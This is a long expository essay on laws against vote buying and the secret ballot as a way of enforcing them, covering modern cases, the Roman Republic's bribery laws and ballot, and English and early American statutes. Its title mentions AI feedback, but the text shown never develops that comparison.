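# Laws against vote buying, the secret ballot as their enforcement, and the case of AI feedback

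## What it takes to buy a vote

Vote buying is giving or promising a private benefit, such as money, food or a job, in return for a vote, for turning out or for staying away from the poll. It has been a crime since the Roman Republic, and *Vote Buying* (Joseph and Vashchanka, 2022), a primer for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, reports that 91.7 percent of countries now ban it. But the practice persists, and according to the primer, a third of voters in Bulgaria, Indonesia, Kenya and the Philippines have admitted that someone offered them cash, food or other goods for their vote during a campaign.

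Governments have fought vote buying by punishing the people who take part in it and by holding elections by secret ballot. A secret ballot leaves voters with no proof of how they voted, so a payer cannot tell whether the money bought anything. A similar problem arises outside elections, for instance with political donations and with the human ratings that developers use to train AI models.

Societies ban the sale of votes because poor people will sell for the least money, which lets buyers gain political power from their poverty. Another reason is that politicians who have paid for their seats have less need to answer to voters and more reason to enrich themselves in office. The sale also harms people who took no part in it, because they too must live with the resulting policies, as *The Puzzling Practice of Paying "Cash for Votes"* (Murugesan and Tyran, 2023) points out.

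A payment counts as vote buying only if the benefit is private. The U.S. Department of Justice's manual on prosecuting election offences lists cash, liquor, lottery chances and food stamps as bribes under federal law. Free rides to the polls and paid leave on election day are lawful because they make voting easier for people who have already decided to vote. Campaign promises are lawful too, even when they would save voters money. In 1979 Carl Brown, a candidate for county commissioner in Kentucky, pledged at a televised press conference to take a lower salary if he won. He won, but a state appeals court likened the pledge to a bribe and ruled that his election could not stand. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982). It accepted that a state may forbid candidates to buy votes, but Brown had offered nothing from his own pocket, and the saving would have gone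 to every taxpayer, including those who voted against him. Private payments usually require a check on how each recipient voted, but a promise like Brown's does not.

### The steps of a purchase

Suppose a voter prefers candidate A but does not care very much who wins, and would vote for candidate B for as little as 5 dollars. If a payer who works for B offers 20 dollars and the voter accepts, the voter comes out 15 dollars ahead and the payer gets a vote that would otherwise have gone to A.

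Buying a vote takes longer than an ordinary purchase because the voter delivers the vote after the deal is made. The payer makes an offer, the voter accepts it, and the payer hands over the money or promises to do so later. The voter then goes to the poll and votes. Finally, the payer checks the vote and, depending on the result, pays the voter, withholds payment, or punishes the voter for breaking the deal.

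Payment can come before or after the vote, and whoever goes first takes a risk. A voter who gets 20 dollars in advance may not vote as agreed, and a payer who promises the money for afterward may not hand it over.

All of these steps were visible in a June 2026 election in Ekiti State, Nigeria. Election monitors reported party agents offering up to 15,000 naira a vote in one area and up to 10,000 in another, according to allAfrica's *Vote-Trading Is an Affront to Credible Democracy* (2026). In other places, agents gave out numbered vouchers that voters could exchange for money later. Ogunrinde (2026), in *Party agents use numbered slips instead of cash for vote buying*, described agents asking voters to show their marked ballots as proof. The vouchers probably helped both sides, because agents could keep the cash until the vote was in and voters had something to claim it with.

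### Why the parties cannot sue

Courts do not enforce illegal bargains, so neither party to a vote contract, the bargain between payer and voter, can sue to enforce it. RVCC's *Legality*, a chapter of a business-law textbook, gives two reasons. Refusing to enforce such bargains may discourage them, and enforcing them would demean the courts. The textbook gives more weight to the second reason, since it is unclear whether the lack of a remedy does much to deter people who make illegal bargains. With some exceptions, a court gives neither party a remedy, even if one has performed and the other has not.

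The rule can hurt either side. In *Nichols v. Mudgett*, decided by the Vermont Supreme Court in 1860, it hurt the voter. A man owed about 150 dollars to a candidate for town representative of Westford, whose party he usually opposed. They agreed that he would do what he could for the candidate, and that a victory would settle the debt. He voted as agreed, but after winning, the candidate sued him for the money. The court found that the agreement was a sale of a vote and therefore void, so the man still owed the debt. The judge wrote that people who make such deals "must be sure to have their price paid them in hand".

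Paying in advance shifts the risk of being cheated to the payer. The Vermont Supreme Court's *Livingston v. Page* (1902) recounts an Illinois case, *Liness v. Hesing*, in which a man seeking a nomination sent another man 20 dollars for his influence and promised 20 more if he won it. The recipient kept the money and helped the sender's opponent. The sender sued to get his 20 dollars back and lost. He had paid for influence over a nomination rather than a vote, but the Vermont judges saw no proper distinction between selling such influence and selling a vote.

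Without courts to enforce the deal, the payer needs another reason to think the voter will vote as agreed. *What Is Vote Buying?* (Schaffer and Schedler, 2005) describes several, and the main ones are trust, fear and verification.

Trust works through personal obligation. Vote brokers in Taiwan, they write, typically approach only their relatives, friends and neighbours, and payers in many places present the money as a gift rather than a price. Suppose the 20 dollars comes from the voter's cousin. If the voter would feel worse about letting the cousin down than about losing 5 dollars, they will vote for B even if nobody is watching. The payer then relies on the voter's conscience, which is hard to judge from outside and even harder to count on among thousands of strangers.

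Brokers can intimidate voters by threatening them with a loss. In Peru and Mexico, brokers made it clear to voters that they would lose access to social programmes if they voted the wrong way. But brokers have to know who was disloyal in order to punish them, which is why Schaffer and Schedler treat surveillance and punishment as inseparable. A bluff can work for a while if voters believe that the broker will find out how they voted.

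That leaves verification, the payer's ability to check that the voter did what was paid for. A payer who can see the vote doesn't need the voter to like them or fear violence from them. They can hold back the 20 dollars until they have seen the vote for B, so a voter who would have voted that way for 5 dollars has good reason to do it.

### How people vote, and who can see it

How easily a payer can verify a vote depends on the method of voting. Britain used voting by voice before 1872. Voters stated their choice aloud in front of officials and the parties' own poll watchers, and a clerk wrote it down beside the voter's name, occupation and address (Teorell, Ziblatt and Lehoucq 2016, *An Introduction to Special Issue*).

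Party-printed tickets are ballot papers that a party supplies, listing only its own candidates. American parties varied the size and colour of their tickets, so a watcher could recognise one on its way to the ballot box. The box was a large transparent glass globe, according to an EBSCO reference article.

With an official secret ballot, the state prints identical papers listing all the candidates, and voters receive one only at the polling place and mark it in private. This system is usually called the Australian ballot, after the colonies that introduced it in the 1850s.

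Voice voting and party tickets are forms of open voting, in which others can learn each person's choice. The payer in the example could check a spoken vote by standing in the crowd, and a ticket by looking at the colour of the paper. With an official secret ballot, the payer can learn only that the voter went to the polling place.

A right to privacy would not be enough to stop the sale, because the voter who stands to gain 15 dollars wants the payer to see the ballot and would gladly give up that right. Teorell and colleagues quote the political scientist Stein Rokkan, who separated two requirements for this reason. Voters must be able to hide their choice from others, and they must be unable to prove it even to people they want to know it. A system that meets both requirements provides mandatory secrecy, which the voter cannot waive. The ballots in Ekiti failed the second requirement wherever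 an agent could get a voter to hold up the marked paper.

### Punishing the trade and removing the check

A ban makes selling a vote riskier, but by itself it does not stop the buyer from checking how the seller voted. Hasen (2000) notes in *Vote Buying* that buying votes in political elections is illegal in every US state and in federal elections. The federal statute, which Murugesan and Tyran quote, applies to both the voter and the payer and allows a fine of up to 10,000 dollars, up to five years in prison, or both.

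The effect on the example depends on the odds of getting caught. Suppose the voter sees one chance in a thousand of a 10,000-dollar fine and ignores the risk of prison. The expected fine is 10 dollars, so the voter now wants 15 dollars instead of 5 and still accepts the offer of 20. If the chance is one in five hundred, the expected fine is 20 dollars, and the voter wants 25 and refuses unless the payer raises the offer. The payer also risks being punished, which lowers what they are willing to spend. A heavy penalty therefore does little if prosecutions are rare, and a payer with enough money can sometimes raise the offer enough to make up for the voter's risk.

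Prosecutions are often rare. Buyer and seller have both agreed to break the law, so neither is eager to report it, and the money tends to pass between people who know each other. Joseph and Vashchanka call the offence notoriously difficult to prove. Some governments try to get one party to report the other by paying informers. Schaffer and Schedler observe that when the reward is large, the buyer has to worry that the voter will take the money, vote for someone else and then go to the police.

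Secrecy acts on a different part of the bargain, the payer's ability to check the vote. Suppose that the voter already has the 20 dollars and is alone in the booth. Voting for A instead of B is worth 5 dollars to them, and the payer will never know how they voted, so they vote for A and keep the money. Murugesan and Tyran add that a payer who expects this has no motive to pay. An Australian politician made the same point about alcohol in the colonial period, saying that no one would bother to buy a voter a drink without being able to check how the voter had voted (Australian Constitution Centre, 2023).

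Under a secret ballot, a bigger offer does not help the payer as it could under a ban, because a voter who has been paid 200 dollars has the same reason to vote for A as one who has been paid 20. The secret ballot works without catching anyone, but someone still has to run the polling place properly and stop voters from showing their ballots, which can require its own rules and penalties.

A teenager in Minnesota put a vote in a presidential election up for sale on eBay with a minimum bid of 10 dollars, and nobody bid. The economist Steven Levitt took this as a sign that one vote is worth almost nothing, because it is almost certain not to decide the election. Benlog's *Understanding the Freakonomics of the Secret Ballot* argues that Levitt missed the main point, which is that the seller could never prove to a buyer how the vote was cast. It adds that Americans did sell their votes before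 the secret ballot arrived. The history supports this reply, since a single vote was hardly more likely to decide a presidential election in 1880 than it is now. The auction itself is weak evidence, because selling the vote was also a felony, and that alone might have kept bidders away.

The secret ballot hides how people vote but not whether they vote, so a payer can still see who stayed at home. It also doesn't stop a voter from keeping a promise to a cousin out of loyalty.

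### Bribery and coercion

People can also get votes through threats. The U.S. Department of Justice calls voter intimidation the "functional opposite" of bribery because it threatens to take away something voters already have, such as a job, a government benefit or their safety, instead of offering them something new.

Suppose that the voter's employer supports B and says that anyone who votes for A will lose a day's pay, worth 20 dollars. Voting for A is worth only 5 dollars to the voter, so they vote for B. The amounts are the same as in the bribe, and the employer likewise has to see the votes to know whose pay to cut. But the threat leaves the voter 5 dollars worse off than if the employer had said nothing, while the bribe left them 15 dollars better off. A successful bribe costs the payer 20 dollars each time, while a successful threat costs almost nothing, because one announcement can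 cover the whole factory and the employer has to carry out the threat only against workers who disobey.

Punishment is a weaker remedy for coercion than for bribery. A bribe leaves money as evidence. Intimidation, according to the department's manual, is likely to be subtle and without witnesses, and proving it depends on frightened people testifying in public against the person who frightened them. The secret ballot requires no such testimony, because it prevents both employers and bribers from checking how someone voted.

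Secrecy also has to be compulsory for voters who would never sell their votes, because it protects them from coercion. If workers could get a receipt showing how they voted, their employer could demand to see it and would treat a refusal as an admission that they had voted the wrong way. Workers are therefore safe only if nobody can get a receipt.

An offer can come with a threat. A vote seller in the Philippines quoted by Schaffer and Schedler explained that refusing a candidate's money could look like defiance and would mark a person as a voter for the other side. Someone in that position may take the 20 dollars mainly because refusing it is dangerous.

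## Roman laws against electoral bribery and the Roman secret ballot

For roughly its last hundred years, the Roman Republic had both a criminal ban on electoral bribery and a secret ballot. Romans elected their officials every year, including the two consuls who headed the government and commanded the armies. A law of 181 BC punished bribery in these elections, and a law of 139 BC introduced written ballots. But the largest bribe on record dates from 54 BC, 85 years after the ballot law.

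### Canvassing and ambitus

The Romans called unlawful electioneering, usually the bribing of voters, ambitus. The word comes from a verb meaning to go around. Candidates in whitened togas went around the public squares with a crowd of supporters, shaking hands, while an attendant told them the names of the people they met.

All of that was lawful, and so was a good deal of generosity. Rich men gave poorer ones food, money and legal help, and these clients repaid their patrons with public support, including votes. Kleinman (2012), in *Ambitus in the Late Roman Republic (80-50 B.C.)*, notes that Romans accepted and even expected gifts from a senator to members of his own tribe, or voting district. A dinner that a patron gave his clients a month before an election could be a bribe or simply something he had done for years.

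Montgomery (2005) writes in *Ambitus* that the definition of ambitus changed with each new statute and that most of the details are lost. Some historians treat the charge mainly as an insult, since a senator would call his own presents gifts and a rival's presents ambitus. Kleinman defines ambitus as an exaggeration of traditional canvassing and argues that the Romans did not see it as corruption. That is hard to accept in full, because the Romans eventually punished ambitus with exile.

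### The laws and their penalties

The historian Livy reports rules about campaigning that predate the main laws against bribery, such as a law of 358 BC that barred candidates from canvassing on market days.

| Year | Law | What it dealt with | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 BC | Cornelia Baebia | Electoral bribery | Possibly a ten-year ban on standing for office |
| 67 BC | Acilia Calpurnia | Bribery, including treating | A fine, expulsion from the Senate and a lifetime ban on office |
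| 63 BC | Tullia | Also gladiator shows before a candidacy, and hired attendants | Ten years' exile |
| 55 BC | Licinia | Organised agents who divided tribes into small groups to secure their votes | Exile, for an unknown period |
| 52 BC | Pompeia | Faster bribery trials and a new way of choosing jurors | Exile, with an escape for those who prosecuted others |
| 18 BC | Julia | Bribery under the emperor Augustus | A five-year ban on office |

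The penalty of 181 BC is the least certain. The Greek historian Polybius wrote that Romans punished bribery with death, and some scholars think he meant this law. Lintott (1990), in *Electoral Bribery in The Roman Republic*, points out that Romans of the period did not execute people for other offences involving money. The evidence for the ten-year ban is an ancient commentary that mentions only a "Cornelian law", which could equally be a later law by the dictator Sulla.

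A clause of the law of 63 BC does survive. The Latin text in Université Grenoble Alpes' *Lex Tullia de Ambitu* forbids anyone to put on gladiatorial shows within two years of standing for office, unless a will has fixed the date. An heir could therefore still hold a show during those two years if the will had set a date within them.

The laws punished candidates and their agents, but there is no sign that any of them punished voters for taking the money, unlike the modern American federal statute, which applies to both sides. A Roman voter who risked nothing had no reason to charge more for his vote, so the ban could deter only the candidate, who might expect to escape punishment. The historian Cassius Dio reports that Gaius Calpurnius Piso, one of the two consuls who carried the law of 67 BC, had himself used bribery to escape a bribery charge, and that the Senate had to force the consuls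 to propose the law.

### The trial of Murena

Even an honest court could have trouble telling a bribe from ordinary campaigning. In 63 BC Lucius Licinius Murena won election as consul for the following year. Servius Sulpicius, a candidate he had beaten, and the senator Cato prosecuted him for ambitus. The orator Cicero, who was consul that year and had just carried the Tullian law, defended him.

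The prosecutors complained that crowds had gone out to meet Murena on his return to Rome and had followed him during the campaign, and that people had received dinners and seats at gladiator shows, tribe by tribe. Cicero agreed that it was illegal to hire a crowd or to hand out dinners and seats to the public at large. But he said that nobody had proved Murena paid the crowd, and that following a candidate was the only favour poor men could do for someone who had helped them. He argued that Murena's friends and relatives had provided the seats and dinners, as Romans had always done for their own tribes.

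The dinners were consistent with both accounts. If Cicero was right, convicting Murena would have punished him for having grateful clients and generous friends, but if the prosecutors were right, any candidate could avoid the law by having a friend pay. To decide between the two accounts, the jury needed to know who had supplied the money and what the guests understood it to mean, and the people who knew had little reason to tell.

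Cicero also argued that acquitting Murena would make Rome safer, a reason unrelated to the dinners. Catiline, another defeated candidate, was leading an armed revolt, and Cicero warned that a conviction would leave Rome with only one consul to face Catiline when the new year began. The jury acquitted Murena, but nobody can tell how many jurors believed he was innocent.

### The four ballot laws

Unlike a bribery law, a secret ballot does not require anyone to decide whether a dinner was a bribe. Before 139 BC, Romans gathered in groups to vote, and each man told an official his choice where others could hear it. Yakobson (1995), in *Secret Ballot and Its Effects in the Late Roman Republic*, suggests that voters were wary of offending their landlords and military commanders as well as their patrons. Ancient writers mention only two cases of open threats against voters, both against soldiers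 or veterans.

Four laws replaced the spoken vote with a written one:

- The Gabinian law of 139 BC covered elections.
- The Cassian law of 137 BC covered trials before the popular assemblies, except for treason.
- The Papirian law of 131 BC covered votes on legislation.
- The Caelian law of 107 BC added treason trials.

In an election, each voter received a small wooden tablet coated with wax and wrote the initials of his candidate on it. He then crossed a raised gangway, called a bridge, and dropped the tablet into a basket. Guards watched the basket, and each candidate could post a guard of his own.

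When the bridges had room for bystanders, they could pressure voters before the tablets went into the basket. In 119 BC Gaius Marius, then a tribune (an official elected by the common people), passed a law to make the bridges narrower, presumably so that voters had to cross in single file. According to Plutarch, the Senate opposed the law and gave in only after Marius threatened to arrest one of the consuls. Other laws banned looking at a voter's tablet or questioning him about it.

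In *de Legibus*, a dialogue about the best laws for a state, Cicero proposes undoing these protections by having the people keep their ballots but let leading citizens see them. His brother Quintus, another speaker in the dialogue, wants to return to open voting because he thinks the ballot has robbed the nobles of their authority. Yakobson thinks that showing the ballot would have been optional under Cicero's plan, but that this would hardly have protected anyone, since refusing would have looked as suspicious as a worker refusing to show an employer a receipt.

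The Roman ballot seems to have kept individual votes secret. Yakobson finds no report from the last decades of the Republic of anyone trying to discover how a man had voted, although writers of the time describe many other election abuses. He admits that a lack of reports is weak evidence, but it is stronger here than for most of Roman history because so many of Cicero's letters and speeches survive.

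Secrecy did not stop other kinds of cheating. When Romans voted on a bill, they received tablets already marked for or against it. In a letter of 61 BC, translated on the website Attalus, Cicero described a vote at which supporters of the politician Clodius occupied the voting bridges and nobody gave out tablets marked yes.

### Why candidates kept paying

Some supporters of the ballot seem to have claimed that it would reduce bribery, since a candidate would not want to pay for votes he could not check. Yakobson argues that it instead increased bribery and drove up the cost of winning.

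Under open voting, a candidate could count on his clients and could pay other voters after hearing them vote. Written ballots prevented both. A voter could take money from three candidates and vote for whichever he liked, so each candidate had to pay in advance, offer enough to compete with the others, and pay people who might not turn up. Milo, who was running for consul of 52 BC, openly gave 1,000 asses, about 250 sesterces, to each voter in the tribes, though some of them probably stayed at home or voted for someone else.

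Candidates hoped that bribes would make voters grateful, but they also had reason to fear what would happen if they gave nothing. Cicero remarked in one speech that people who regularly took bribes were the worst enemies of any candidate whose money had not reached them. By then bribes had become something like an entrance fee, since paying them won few votes but candidates who didn't pay lost votes.

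All the candidates would have saved money if they had stopped bribing voters together, but one who stopped alone risked losing. Lintott notes that the candidates for tribune agreed to give up bribery in 54 BC. But the candidates for consul spent so much that summer that interest rates in Rome doubled, from a third of a percent a month to two thirds.

Bribes did not always work. In 70 BC, Cicero ran for aedile while prosecuting Verres, a former governor of Sicily, for extortion. Verres sent ten baskets of Sicilian money to bribery agents to have him defeated, but Cicero won. Yakobson thinks many voters probably took the money and then voted for Cicero, which they could do safely because nobody saw their ballots.

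It is harder to show that the ballot caused the increase in bribery. The best-known cases come from 70 BC and later, at least two generations after the Gabinian law, and much else had changed by then. Yakobson himself names two other causes. Conquest had made politicians richer and provincial commands more profitable, and poor farmers had moved to the city with little to sell except their votes. Kleinman adds that Sulla's reforms had made the competition for office fiercer. The ballot clearly didn't stop bribery and probably changed how candidates paid, but they might have spent as much without it.

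Kleinman also doubts that the main purpose of ambitus was to buy the votes of poorer citizens, and argues that the spending displayed a candidate's status. If so, a candidate had no need to check how anyone voted, and the secret ballot would not have bothered him. This could explain a public feast, but not why some candidates promised money that they would pay only if they got the votes.

### Paying a whole tribe

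Roman candidates could make such promises because Romans voted in groups. The tribal assembly, which chose junior officials and passed most laws, had 35 tribes, and each tribe cast one vote, decided by a majority of its members present. The assembly that elected the consuls had 193 groups called centuries, arranged mainly by wealth, and each century also cast one vote. The ballot hid each man's choice, but officials announced the result for every tribe and century.

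A candidate could therefore promise money to a tribe or century and pay only if it voted for him. This gave its members a reason to support him even though he could not check how any one of them voted. The incentive was weaker in a large group, where a single vote seldom changed the result. Modern models of such payments address this problem.

Some agents negotiated the bargain, others held the money until it was due, and distributors, called divisores, handed it out to the voters. Having a third person hold the money made it harder for a candidate to win and then refuse to pay. The numbered vouchers in Ekiti also gave voters some protection, but voters had to trust the party to honour them.

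People knew who the distributors were. According to Attalus, Cicero reminded his friend Atticus in a letter of 60 BC that a certain tribune's father used to distribute money to Atticus's tribe. The year before, the Senate had tried to push distributors out of politics by making it an offence to keep them in one's house. People thought the decree was aimed at one of the consuls.

The largest known promise came in the 54 BC race for consul. Two candidates offered ten million sesterces to the century that voted first. The other centuries would hear its result before they voted. Officials chose this century by lot on election day, so the candidates could not have paid it in advance without paying every century that might be drawn.

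But paying voters beforehand remained the usual method, according to Yakobson. Voters preferred it, and competing candidates had to offer good terms. Tribes were also too large and mixed for a candidate to control easily. Most rural tribes combined several separate parts of Italy, so a candidate could not tell from a tribe's result which town had failed to support him.

### The bill that punished only those who paid

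In 61 BC the tribune Lurco proposed a bill under which a candidate who promised a tribe money would go unpunished if he did not pay, but would owe every tribe 3,000 sesterces for life if he did. Cicero joked that Clodius already obeyed the law, because he always promised money and never paid it. The Senate approved the bill, but the people never voted on it.

Yakobson reads the bill as a way for politicians to protect themselves. If a tribe accepted a candidate's promise of money and then voted for someone else, the candidate could keep his money and face no penalty for the offer. Yakobson argues that a real attempt to stop bribery would have punished the promise too, because a promise can influence voters even if the candidate never pays.

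The bill might have made promises less believable, though. A winning candidate already had some reason to keep his money, and the bill would have given him another. Voters who knew this would have trusted him less and might have asked for cash in advance, so he would again have been paying for votes he could not check. Cicero does not say in his letter whether Lurco had thought of this.

The fine may also have been too small to matter. It was 3,000 sesterces for each of the 35 tribes, or 105,000 in total, about one percent of the sum promised to a single century seven years later. Lintott observes that the penalty would be very low unless the candidate had to pay it every year, and it is unclear from the Latin whether he did.

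### Who gained from the bribes and the prosecutions

Lintott finds it hard to refute the suggestion that the same sort of men would have governed Rome without bribery, although it sometimes decided which of them won office. Over the Republic's last two hundred years, most consuls were sons or grandsons of consuls. Lintott also suggests that bribes may make elections less predictable by loosening older ties between voters and powerful families. Yakobson agrees that nobles kept their hold on the high offices, but argues that they had to work harder and spend more on voters to do so.

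The bribery still did harm, because much of the money came from people in the provinces, who had no say in the elections. In 54 BC, Marcus Scaurus was running for consul while on trial for extorting money from the province he had governed. His prosecutors feared that he would use the money to buy the consulship, delay the trial, and then rob more provinces before anyone could hold him to account.

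Politicians also used the bribery laws against their rivals. Murena and Gnaeus Plancius were both prosecuted by men they had beaten in elections, Plancius under the Licinian law in 54 BC. In 52 BC Pompey, then sole consul, used his new law to drive political enemies into exile, among them Gaius Memmius. A convicted man could escape punishment by successfully prosecuting someone else, which encouraged further accusations. Pompey also banned character testimonials from trials that year, but Lintott notes that he ignored the ban when his ally Munatius Plancus was the defendant.

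A man prosecuted for partisan reasons could still be guilty. Cicero's letters identify Memmius as one of the two candidates responsible for the promise of ten million sesterces. Kleinman argues that senators used the laws to advance their own careers but also wanted to control spending that was making politics unstable. Global Anticorruption Blog's *When Anticorruption Begets Corruption* claims that the late laws hastened the Republic's decline. Those laws gave rivals another way to destroy each other, but armies were already fighting for control of the state, so it is difficult to say how much the bribery trials contributed to the decline.

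Augustus kept holding elections and issued the milder law of 18 BC. A second law ten years later made candidates put down a deposit, which they lost if a court convicted them of bribery. Augustus's successor Tiberius moved the elections from the people to the Senate, and in time the emperors made the appointments themselves. The jurist Modestinus later explained that the bribery law no longer applied in the city of Rome because the people did not choose its officials. It remained in force in provincial towns, which still held elections.

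## English and American statutes against vote buying

Parliament passed five main statutes against electoral bribery between 1696 and 1883, and bribery remained common under the first four. British voting was public until 1872, so anyone who paid a voter could check how he voted. The early laws also relied mostly on defeated candidates to bring cases, and those candidates had often paid voters themselves. American lawmakers copied many of the English rules, which were similarly hard to enforce.

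### The laws of 1696 and 1729

The Treating Act of 1696 forbade candidates for Parliament to give or promise voters money, food, drink or entertainment in order to win. Its text, in British History Online's *An Act for preventing Charge and Expence in Elections of Members*, also covers gifts to a whole town, so promising a new market hall to win votes was illegal too. The only penalty was losing the seat, so candidates who bribed voters and still lost went unpunished, as did the voters who took the bribes. The ban also began only when the crown ordered an election or a seat fell vacant, so candidates could treat voters in the months and years before.

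Under the Bribery Act of 1729, anyone who bought or sold a vote owed 500 pounds and permanently lost the right to vote or hold municipal office. Any member of the public could sue for the money. If a candidate or any two voters asked, each voter had to swear before voting that he had taken no money, gift or job for his vote. The act also gave offenders a reason to betray each other, because an offender who exposed another within a year of the election escaped every penalty if this led to a conviction.

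ECPPEC's *Bribery*, from a history project at Newcastle University, values five guineas in 1770 at almost 500 pounds today, which would make the fine about 45,000 pounds. But bribery remained widespread, and payers learned to disguise it. In the small borough of Hindon, householders received up to 20 guineas each over the campaign of 1774. Many had collected five guineas at a pub in February 1773, signing notes as if they were taking out loans, and one witness testified that nobody in the room said what the money was for. Others got coins in a twist of paper passed off as tobacco. In Northampton, Lord Spencer's agents handed out sandwiches with guineas inside.

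The oath did little good because candidates rarely asked for it. A candidate who demanded it of his opponent's voters could expect his own voters to face the same demand, and some rivals agreed before the campaign not to ask for it. In Liverpool, officials administered it only three times between 1796 and 1830.

### Who brought the cases

People usually challenged a corrupt election by petitioning the House of Commons to cancel the result. For most of the eighteenth century, MPs judged these petitions along party lines. ECPPEC's *Controverted Elections* describes members shouting "Victory" in 1741 when the opposition won a post that gave it influence over how petitions were handled. From 1770, a committee of 15 MPs heard each petition. This system was meant to be impartial, but it was slow and expensive.

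Most of the voters in New Shoreham belonged to a club called the Christian Society, whose main purpose was to sell the town's seats in Parliament, according to the 1771 statute reproduced in *New Shoreham Election Corruption*. A buyer could make one bargain with the club instead of dozens with individual voters, much as a Roman candidate could with a tribe. Parliament took the vote away from the club members it named.

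Convictions were easiest when the losing candidate had not bought votes himself. In 1818 an agent for Sir Manasseh Lopes paid 40 voters in Grampound 35 pounds each. John Teed, a losing candidate, had repeatedly demanded the oath during the poll, and he petitioned against the result. According to ECPPEC, the winners offered him 7,800 pounds to drop the petition, more than five times what the votes had cost. He refused and became the chief witness at the trial where Lopes and 23 voters were convicted. Grampound lost its seats in 1821.

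Larger towns were harder to punish. Liverpool's by-election of 1830 cost about 100,000 pounds, and a surviving copy of the poll book lists the amount of each bribe beside the voter's name. Some voters took the winner's money and voted for his opponent, even though voting was public. The Commons cancelled the election, but in 1832 about 1,300 Liverpool voters took bribes of 10 to 60 pounds. A bill to disfranchise the town passed the Commons in 1834 but failed in the Lords.

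### The acts of 1809 and 1854

In the smallest boroughs, a landowner who controlled the voters could sell the seat itself. John Christian Curwen, the MP for Carlisle, introduced a bill in 1809 to stop this trade. It would have required candidates and voters to swear an oath against bribery, and it covered bribes before, during and after an election. The government removed the oath and limited the ban on paying for seats with public jobs to cases of "express" agreement.

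Opponents of that word pointed out that nobody would put such a bargain in writing. One MP said in the final debate (Hansard, *HC Deb 12 June 1809 vol 14 cc990-1015*) that the same principle applied to murder would require witnesses to the killing. Lord Folkestone proposed retitling the measure as a bill to give the Treasury a monopoly on the sale of seats, since ministers had jobs to offer and other buyers had only cash. His proposal lost by 133 votes to 28.

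Members also explained in the debate why the older laws had failed. William Adam, a lawyer and MP, complained that often nobody was willing to petition, that the Commons refused petitions more than 14 days after Parliament met, and that evidence was lacking. Another member, Henry Thornton, said that candidates were evading the law by paying voters 14 days after the election. These voters had to trust the candidate to pay them.

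Curwen's Act had some effect on ministers. Lord Liverpool, the prime minister, wrote in 1812 that it had ended money deals between the government and the owners of boroughs. But private sellers carried on, and by 1821 Curwen himself called the act "totally inefficacious" and said nobody had ever used it, according to History of Parliament's *CURWEN (formerly CHRISTIAN), John Christian (1756-1828)*. Both men may have been right, because a minister risked his reputation if a purchase came out, even though he was very unlikely to be convicted.

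The Corrupt Practices Prevention Act of 1854 defined bribery much more fully, to include loans and promises as well as gifts, and payments to someone else on a voter's behalf. It also gave the first specific definition of undue influence, which covered threats and force against voters. But it punished only candidates for treating, so their friends could still buy drinks for voters. Official auditors had to publish each candidate's expenses, but candidates who paid bribes were unlikely to report them. Parliament abolished the auditors in 1863.

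### Judges replace MPs

In 1868 Parliament made judges responsible for trying election petitions. One of the first cases came from Norwich, where Sir Henry Stracey, a Conservative, had won a seat that November. The judge found no sign of bribery early on polling day, when the Liberals had a considerable majority. He believed that people then bribed voters extensively to get Stracey elected, and continued until the poll closed. According to UK Parliament's account, he declared the election void, and a later petition overturned the Liberal J. H. Tillett's victory in the next election.

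The timing shows that open voting also let payers wait to spend money until they knew it was necessary. Stracey's supporters could follow the count during the day, see that he was losing and estimate how many votes he needed.

Royal commissioners then investigated the city and listed the people who had given or taken bribes. *An Act to disfranchise certain Voters of the City of Norwich* followed in July 1870. Judges had no party to protect, but they could try a case only if someone was willing to bring and pay for it.

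### The Corrupt and Illegal Practices Prevention Act of 1883

The general election of 1880 was one of the most corrupt of the century, despite the new judges and the secret ballot. *Tackling the problem of electoral corruption* (Rix, 2024) recounts that petitions unseated 18 MPs and that commissioners named 9,000 guilty people in just eight constituencies. In Gloucester they found well over a third of the voters guilty, and one councillor had personally handed out £1,382. Candidates also disguised bribes as wages by hiring clerks and messengers who did no work.

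Sir Henry James, the attorney general, responded with the 1883 Act, which limited the total a candidate could spend. Earlier laws required proof that a payment was meant to influence a vote. Under the new act, a candidate who knowingly went over the limit broke the law whatever the money was spent on. The limit depended on the type and size of the constituency. The act also restricted the number of paid workers and campaign offices, and required candidates to appoint an agent to handle their election expenses.

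The penalties, set out in vLex's *Corrupt and Illegal Practices Prevention Act 1883*, were severe:

- Anyone convicted of bribery, treating or undue influence faced up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 200 pounds, and could not vote or hold public office for seven years.
- A candidate who had bribed voters, or knew that someone was doing it for him, could never again represent that constituency.
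- A candidate whose agents had done it without his knowledge lost his seat and could not stand there for seven years.

Under the rule about agents, an English candidate could no longer save his seat simply by showing that he had not known what his agents were doing. Murena's defence in 63 BC had been similar: his friends and relatives had provided the dinners. James had wanted up to two years of hard labour for treating, but he reduced the maximum to one year because MPs worried that harsh sentences would make the public sympathise with the offenders.

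The act also made cases easier to prove. It required the Director of Public Prosecutions, a government lawyer, to attend the trials of election petitions and prosecute offenders, according to Wheelhouse's *The Corrupt Practices Prevention Act 1883*, an 1885 guide for lawyers and campaigners. Witnesses had to answer questions even about their own crimes, but could receive a certificate protecting them from prosecution.

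Declared spending fell from 1,737,300 pounds in 1880 to 1,026,646 in 1885, even though the electorate grew from about 3.2 million to 5.7 million. After 1885, no general election led to more than five MPs losing their seats for corrupt or illegal practices. But Rix (2025), in *A ‘revolution’ in electioneering?*, cautions that reforms in 1884 and 1885 had also abolished many small boroughs and created larger electorates, which made bribery less practical.

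Spending also shifted to areas the act did not cover. Liberals claimed that the drink trade had spent 100,000 pounds helping Conservatives in 1892, none of which appeared in the candidates' accounts. Between elections, MPs gave to churches, cricket clubs and charities in their constituencies. One complained in 1897 that whenever a local pig, cow or horse died, its owner asked him to help buy another. Bills to ban such gifts failed in 1911 and 1912, partly because people expected rich landowners and employers to be generous whether or not they sat in Parliament.

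Petitions in Britain are now used mainly to correct administrative mistakes. Democratic Audit's *Election petitions remain important to the integrity of UK elections* (2019) found that most successful ones since 1977 had done this, chiefly in local elections.

### American colonies and states

Virginia passed a law in 1705 that closely followed the Treating Act, but candidates ignored it. When George Washington ran for the colony's assembly in 1758, his friends gave the voters about 160 gallons of rum, punch, wine, beer and cider, and he won easily. James Madison refused to treat voters in 1777 and lost to a tavern keeper. Madison's supporters petitioned against the result, but the assembly dismissed the complaint for lack of evidence.

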